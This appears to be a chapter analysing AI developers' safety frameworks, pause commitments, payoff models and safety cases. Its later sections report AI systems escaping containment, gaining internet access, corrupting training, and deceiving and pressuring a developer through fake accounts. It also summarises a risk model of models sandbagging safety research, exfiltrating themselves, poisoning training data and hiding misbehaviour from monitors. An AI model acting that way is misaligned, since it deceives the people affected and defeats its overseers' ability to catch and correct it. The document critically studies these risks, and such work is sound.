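OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help with known threats beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Critical means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

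Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. These address a weakness of any single threshold: a model just below it triggers no response. At a tracked level, the company must already assess the risk and take proportionate measures, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Some of the details in the table come from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

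| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; loss of control |
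| Thresholds | Four, described in words | High and Critical in each area | Critical levels, with lower tracked levels in some areas |
| Testing | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for much more capable models | Automated tests before each covered release; deeper studies if the safety group asks for them | Early-warning tests, then a judgement on whether the risk is acceptable |
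| Safeguards for use | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | A safety case before broad release |
| Protection of weights | ASL-3 security or better; research projects on stronger security | A defined High standard; no Critical standard yet | For misuse, RAND level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
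| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and Trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | An internal governance body |
| If safeguards are not ready | Delay only under stated conditions | No release at High; halt development at Critical | No broad release |
| If a rival is less careful | Separates its own plans from its advice to the industry | May lower its safeguards, but must say so, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk | Notes that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

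OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest in the table. The company promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before building one.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 18 August it said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

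OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests, restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and added monitors that can stop unauthorized actions. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve, so OpenAI must rely on classifiers and monitors to catch those.

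OpenAI acted before it had proof, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. But partial pauses satisfy the requirement to "halt further development" only on a generous reading, and the framework leaves that interpretation to OpenAI's own leadership. The more serious problem is that OpenAI had made an if-then commitment without specifying what would count as adequate safeguards at the Critical level. It had to work that out in under four weeks, with a nearly finished model that it wanted to release.

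Another weakness of policies that match safeguards to a model's estimated abilities is that they fail when the estimate is too low. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model that escaped in the Hugging Face break-in had no monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for every model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

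### Scores, weaker policies and companies with none

Stelling and colleagues scored the policies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. For each criterion, they looked for a relevant passage in each company's policy and scored it from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary passage. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

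Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The other seven scored 18% or less. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from existing policies.

Besides the missing risk tolerances, the most common gap was that companies test for the harms on their lists but almost none commits to looking for new ones. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its threat scenarios were. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Oversight was also weak, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero on internal audit and a median score of zero for having a senior executive responsible for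 risk.

A ranking based only on policy texts can mislead. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the study, but the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's document described threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind's used vaguer wording, which may reflect who drafted them more than how safely either company works. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its RSP. Under the study's rules, version 3 would probably lose points for turning promises into aims and gain some for its compulsory reports.

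The texts also don't show whether companies follow their policies. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft policy. It released the model without the usual report on its tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. In August, xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final policy. Cohere's policy rejects planning for self-replicating or autonomous AI on the grounds that research on the danger is immature. The research is immature, but that is a poor reason for a developer not to prepare.

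When Stelling and colleagues checked, six companies that had promised a policy at the Seoul summit had not delivered one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a policy. Zhipu and DeepSeek make the two open models that AISI found to be only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. An ability that leads OpenAI or Anthropic to add safeguards may therefore soon appear in a model that anyone can download, from a developer with no published thresholds.

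## Competition and the promise to pause

A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses revenue and research time, and a rival may release a model with the same dangers anyway. If every developer reasons this way, none holds back, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

### Two companies and a pause

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The payoffs in the table are made up, and A's comes first in each cell.

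| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developers A and B both pause, the danger falls and neither loses customers to the other. If only A pauses, B takes A's customers, and A is still exposed to the danger from B's models.

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

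Continuing is worth exactly 1 more than pausing here, whatever the rival does, so a penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice if violations are always caught. If a company is caught only with probability q, it pauses when the penalty F is large enough that qF > 1. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if inspectors catch more than half of all violations.

Verification without a penalty has no effect in this table, because A would continue even if it were certain that B had paused. It can help if continuing alone is less attractive. The company that builds a dangerous system first might be among its victims, so suppose the payoff from continuing alone is 2 instead of 4. A company now prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and to continue if its rival continues. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability p, it expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from continuing. It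 therefore pauses if p is above one half, and inspections that raise p past that point could be enough without a penalty. Much of the disagreement about pausing is about whether a company gains more by continuing alone than it would if both paused.

A matching promise can work even with the original payoffs. If A promises to pause for as long as B does, and B believes it, B can get only 3 by pausing or 1 by continuing, since A would soon continue too. The promise can fail if A takes too long to notice that B has cheated. If B can continue in secret for a share d of the period, it gets 4d + (1 − d), or 1 + 3d, which exceeds 3 when d is more than two thirds. In practice, a much shorter delay could be too long, because a secret head start in AI might be permanent.

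The real industry has more than two companies, and a single company that refuses to pause can undo an agreement among the others. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer that everyone continue, and then no assurance that its rivals will pause will persuade it to do the same.

### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its own safeguards weren't sufficient, but included an escape clause. In the 2023 version, this covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones passed a capability threshold or was about to. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

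In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

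Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

The new policy is based on the bottom-left and top-right cells of the table. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

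The old policy was in effect to pause unless a rival continued, and the new one is to continue unless rivals hold back. With perfect information about rivals, the two rules could lead to the same result. But companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models, so the default matters a great deal. Two companies following the old rule would both start by holding back, while two following the new rule would both continue as each waited for evidence about the other. GovAI similarly noted that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

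Anthropic kept two promises to delay, and both apply only to models past its automated-research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

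Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises roughly match, but applying them requires a lot of evidence. One careless competitor, or even just a secretive one, can stop the second promise from applying. Anthropic concedes that it often won't be able to tell whether the conditions hold. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

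### Karnofsky's defense and the charge of broken trust

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it as an improvement regardless of the political climate. He argued that nobody had known enough in 2023 to choose the right binding promises. A badly chosen promise can force a company into expensive work that does little for safety, or lead staff to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. He said a long voluntary pause was never a main aim of scaling policies. He had hoped they would lead companies to build safeguards and give regulators a model to copy.

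Karnofsky also saw no way to protect model weights from state hackers within about two years without stopping development, possibly for much longer. He did not want Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, especially on evidence that outsiders would find unconvincing. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

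That last argument seems the best of them. But when declaring a threshold requires less of a company, the company can more easily be honest about it, and the declaration protects people less.

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and if it wasn't going to, they preferred that it drop the promise openly rather than keep it and use the escape clause later. They also valued the new Risk Reports, particularly because these cover models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released.

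They still had substantial worries that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They added that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation than it has.

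Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that it was better to abandon the promise to pause openly than to break it quietly later, but still called this a broken promise. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects evidence of what Anthropic's staff had told people. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, once rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy stated when Anthropic would pause, and called the conditions "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change.

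Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revision and contained the escape clause. Mowshowitz answers that the clause was written for emergencies in which a rival crossed a threshold first, and that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

Mowshowitz's evidence suggests that outsiders had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it was. Some supported Anthropic or went to work there partly because of the promise. The damage also affects future agreements, since a matching promise changes a rival's behavior only if the rival believes it.

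### The AI-research threshold

The first serious test of the new policy came from its threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold is also a condition of both of Anthropic's promises to delay.

Anthropic's models can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is if they are able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is if AI progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of that speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further if it continues.

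"Double" means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally triple the computing power they use each year and also triple what they get out of each unit of it, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup" per year. Two years at that rate give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), which a company progressing at double speed achieves in one year.

This takes far more than doubling the researchers' productivity. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three years of ordinary efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra worked out what this would require of the researchers, using a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

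rate of efficiency gains ∝ √(labor × experiment computing power)

Labor has to increase ninefold to triple the rate without more computing power. Cotra allowed for some uncertainty and put the figure at four to nine times, then raised it to roughly ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, but such self-reports are weak evidence. The required increase also depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, the researchers would have to be faster still.

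Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold. Before February 2026 it also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic removed the lower threshold in the February rewrite and revised the remaining one in April and again in July. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI did much of the research but overall progress was steady or slowing, perhaps because other sources of progress were running out. This applies even if progress without AI would have been dramatically slower.

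### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

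METR, which read the private version, calculated that one set of Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a scale-up of about 76-fold (9^1.97) instead of 81-fold. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two, so "less than 2" was accurate but misleading.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not. METR published the review on 5 November, along with its broader finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, which AP (2026) reported the same day.

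Anthropic's own position changed over the course of the filings for its share offering. In the first, on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and it deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

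The policy sensibly allows decisions based on expectations. Benchmark results reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size and date of the expected acceleration, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

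The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Just before the largest share offering on record, the old policy would have given Anthropic a strong financial reason to keep the estimate at 1.97. Under the new policy, it had much less to lose by admitting that it had crossed the line.

Anthropic does not have to pause when it crosses this threshold, but it does have to carry out ambitious research projects on security. It must also keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. It has to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. It also has to get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty program, a goal it says it reached in October. Risk Reports must cover progress on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

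Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry at this point. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. In its filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

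### The pauses that did happen

OpenAI paused training twice. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

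OpenAI paused alone both times. This is consistent with the payoff table, because a pause of under two weeks sets a company back far less than the years that Karnofsky had in mind. But it does show that "we can't pause alone" is too broad an excuse, since a company can stop for long enough to find out what went wrong and fix its containment without falling far behind. Both pauses followed accidents, though, whereas scaling policies are supposed to make companies stop before one happens.

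Anthropic's halt, announced on 30 November, covers the general release of new advanced models. This limits misuse by the public but does much less about automated research, because a model can speed up research without being released. In August, Anthropic had already said it did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about the company if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, and a halt to releases would have to last much longer than a few days to count.

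### Proposals to slow down together

By June 2026 Anthropic was openly asking for a joint pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which AI agents build and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. These terms are very hard to meet, since they require at least one foreign competitor to take part and some way of checking on every lab.

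In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to stop before the others. In the payoff model, such tools would raise the chance of detecting cheating and shorten the time a company could cheat.

Public pressure grew in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 9 September over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and the announcement spread widely online. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how company chief executives added to the attention by calling for a slowdown. The first concern Dario Amodei gave in his call was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman,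 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed his call, according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

If these four meant what they said, the leaders of several of the largest developers would rather everyone slowed down than continued. But a chief executive loses nothing by calling for a slowdown that depends on rivals' agreement, and gains if the rivals slow down first.

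Anthropic's share-offering documents are more revealing, because investors can sue over false statements. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. On that reading, Anthropic believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and has told its investors that it will continue development.

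Critics saw hypocrisy in Anthropic's conduct. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and other signatories published the MisAnthropic Statement. As quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The description is fair, but the payoff table predicts the same behavior from a company that sincerely wants a joint pause and doesn't expect one. A company's sincerity is therefore a poor guide to what it will do, and changing the payoffs matters more. Amodei took a step toward that in November when he proposed legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to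 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.

OpenAI proposed an agreement between companies. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's November 2026 article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that their suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

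perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. At one in five, the perplexity is 5, so lower is better. The measure is attractive for an agreement between rivals because it needs no human graders and doesn't top out at 100% as an exam does.

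Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An agent can get much better at long tasks without getting better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A developer might also train a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its useful skills. In the payoff table, that developer would appear to pause but receive the 4 for continuing alone.

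Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. This objection is serious because OpenAI had partly paused that stage of training in August over what its agents did. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, which gives OpenAI a little of the information about a rival that any matching promise would require.

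## Safety cases and company risk reports

A company that keeps developing powerful models has to explain why the risk is acceptable, whatever its rivals do. AI companies have started to write that explanation as a safety case, a form borrowed from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave the company to show how it has met it. This makes safety cases attractive for a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

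### How a safety case is built

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that knows a lot of biology. Its safety case begins with a top claim, such as "Over the next year, offering this model to the public with its current filters will add very little to the chance of a biological attack." The claim covers only that model, setting and period, so the company needs a new case if any of them changes. The company also has to define "very little", because otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

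The company then divides the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check. Here, they might be that the filters deny useful help to nearly everyone who wants it for an attack, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. An argument connects the sub-claims to the top claim. Here, the argument is that an attacker can get help from the model only by going through the filters or around them. Evidence, such as jailbreak trials and security tests, supports the sub-claims. The company also states its doubts, which engineers call defeaters. For example, an employee might copy the weights, or the testers might have missed a kind of jailbreak. The company should answer each doubt or admit that it can't.

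The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if there is reason to think the test covers what a real attacker would do, and a critic would want to examine that reason. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, using systems such as Goal Structuring Notation, which makes a missing step easier to notice.

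### Why "the model can't do it" stops working

Developers usually argue that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. The first argument is the most convenient, because if a model is useless for making weapons, it doesn't matter who uses it or whether someone steals the weights. But developers are also spending heavily to make their models more capable, so the argument may not hold for later models.

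Anthropic's successive reports on sabotage, meaning deliberate harm by a misaligned model, show how quickly this argument can weaken. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's first claim was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR agreed, though it thought very expensive scaffolding could plausibly have made the model reliable at hour-long software tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic still cited limited ability at long software tasks. By May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

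In August, Anthropic's first claim was that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The argument now allowed for models that could do serious work, provided they couldn't undermine oversight without leaving evidence. This is a narrower inability argument, and it will also weaken as models improve.

A developer that can't argue that its model is incapable of causing harm must argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model isn't inclined to cause it. A model's good intentions do little to stop a user who hides the purpose of a request, so a safety case about misuse then depends on safeguards.

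### A worked misuse case

Suppose that people make 50 serious attempts at a biological attack each year. Without AI, 0.1% of them succeed, and with the help of an unguarded model, 0.5% do. These numbers are invented. If safeguards deny the model's help to a share s of the attempts, the expected number of successes per year is:

50 × (0.001s + 0.005(1 − s)) = 0.25 − 0.2s

| | Attempts that get the model's help | Expected successes a year |
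|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.05 |
| Safeguards stop 95% | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| Safeguards stop 50% | 25 | 0.15 |
| No safeguards | 50 | 0.25 |

If s is 95%, the model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one every hundred years. If s is 50%, it adds one every ten years. The company could reasonably call the first figure "very little" but not the second, so its case depends on s. Even small changes near the top of the range matter, since going from 95% to 90% doubles the number of successful attacks the model adds.

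The other inputs are guesses too. The number of attempts matters less if the company claims only that its model adds little to the existing danger, because the increase is 20% whether there are 50 attempts or 500. The success rates matter more. If an unguarded model raised the success rate to 2% instead of 0.5%, the expected number of attacks would still be almost twice what it would be without AI, even with safeguards that stopped 95% of attempts.

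No company has measured s directly. In Anthropic's trial in early 2025, 4.4% of artificial jailbreak prompts got past its classifiers. That figure is for single prompts, whereas s is for whole attempts, in which an attacker can send many prompts. If each prompt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and the company might close the account before the twentieth prompt. So s could be well above or below the roughly 95% of prompts that the classifiers blocked.

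The risk also depends on whom the safeguards stop. Suppose that 45 of the 50 attempts are by novices who would fail even with the model, and five are by skilled groups. Each skilled group has a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with the model, so the expected number of successes is the same as before, 0.05 without AI and 0.25 with an unguarded model. If the safeguards stop every novice but only half of the skilled groups, they still stop 95% of attempts, but the expected number of successes is 0.15, the same as when they stopped half of all attempts. Skilled attackers are probably better at beating filters, so safeguards that stop a high percentage of attempts overall could still have a serious weakness.

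Some conversations may never reach the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The added danger was probably small, because people doing paid work for Anthropic are unlikely to attempt attacks, but a jailbreak trial would not have revealed the gap even if the filters had scored perfectly.

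A company can't quickly correct a bad estimate from experience. If attacks succeed at a rate of 0.06 a year, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 94%. At a rate of 0.15, it is still 86%. Years without a successful attack would reveal little about which estimate was right, so the company has to look for better evidence in trials with skilled attackers and checks for unfiltered access.

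### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of the August 2026 Risk Report is a much larger argument of this kind. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, principally Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It addresses the risk of a model deliberately tampering with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. This excludes honest mistakes, even those that do the same damage.

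Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research, or actively undermine it. It could hide flaws in code to help later models, or corrupt the data used to train them. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also interfere with research at another AI developer, or with decisions in a major government.

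*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, sets out how Anthropic divides up the danger. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, Anthropic reasons with the same product:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

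The total is the sum for the three kinds. Anthropic makes these claims about the parts:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would precautions prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

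Much of the table depends on Claim 1, about covert capabilities. Anthropic has not seen its models secretly working against it, but this is reassuring only if it would have noticed such behavior. The evidence for the claim is that models did poorly in tests at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognize these tests.

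Under Claim 2, Anthropic acknowledges that the models misbehave, but argues that the misbehavior it has seen came from trying too hard to complete a task and was neither catastrophic nor covert. However, when it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of AISI's cybersecurity incident, in which Mythos 5 reportedly used fake accounts to pressure a software developer. This was a serious gap in the evidence about known misbehavior, because the incident involved deceiving people outside the test.

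For Claim 3, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, did not show severe pervasive misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behavior was easy to see.
- Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.
- Its alignment assessment gave such misalignment many chances to show itself.

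The LessWrong post calls the second line weak, and Anthropic became less confident in it after the Hugging Face break-in. The first line assumes Claim 1, since earlier models could also have hidden their misalignment. The fourth depends on how much evaluation awareness distorts the assessment. Mowshowitz still accepts the claim, because pervasive misbehavior would probably have shown up somewhere.

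Anthropic is less confident about Claim 4. A model might behave well except when it is sure that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. This would be context-dependent misalignment, and it would appear in the situations where bad behavior would do the most damage. Anthropic argues that the harm would still be low because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models can't. This is another inability argument, so it should be reconsidered with each new model.

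Part of Claim 5 is a chain of four steps. A model set on causing harm would probably try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, Anthropic would notice at least one, and Anthropic would then act in time. Even if each step is likely, the whole chain may not be very likely. If each step had a 90% chance given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

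The break-ins during cybersecurity tests are evidence against the third step. They don't refute it, because they happened in tests and this part of Claim 5 covers internal work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found one of the break-ins only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The models weren't hiding anything, yet Anthropic missed misbehavior for seven months, so it needs strong evidence that it would notice concealed misbehavior.

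Claim 6 covers the worst case, in which a model is broadly misaligned and nobody knows. Anthropic says only that precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks even this is too optimistic, because a company that had missed such a large problem would probably not have stopped its effects either.

The remaining claims are that the eight pathways are sufficient (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8). For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that inserting a capable backdoor undetected would be difficult and that few people would have a motive. Claim 7 rests mostly on Anthropic having thought hard about what could go wrong, which is a weak basis for ruling out surprises, especially since the people who listed the pathways could prepare an answer to each one. Anthropic's list concentrates on intentional harm, but Mowshowitz points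 out that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident, including corruption of its training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

Anthropic concluded that these claims implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had grown. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating was "very low" in February and that the company attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its rating in response to bad news, but readers can't tell how large the change was because neither rating is a number.

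### When one claim supports the others

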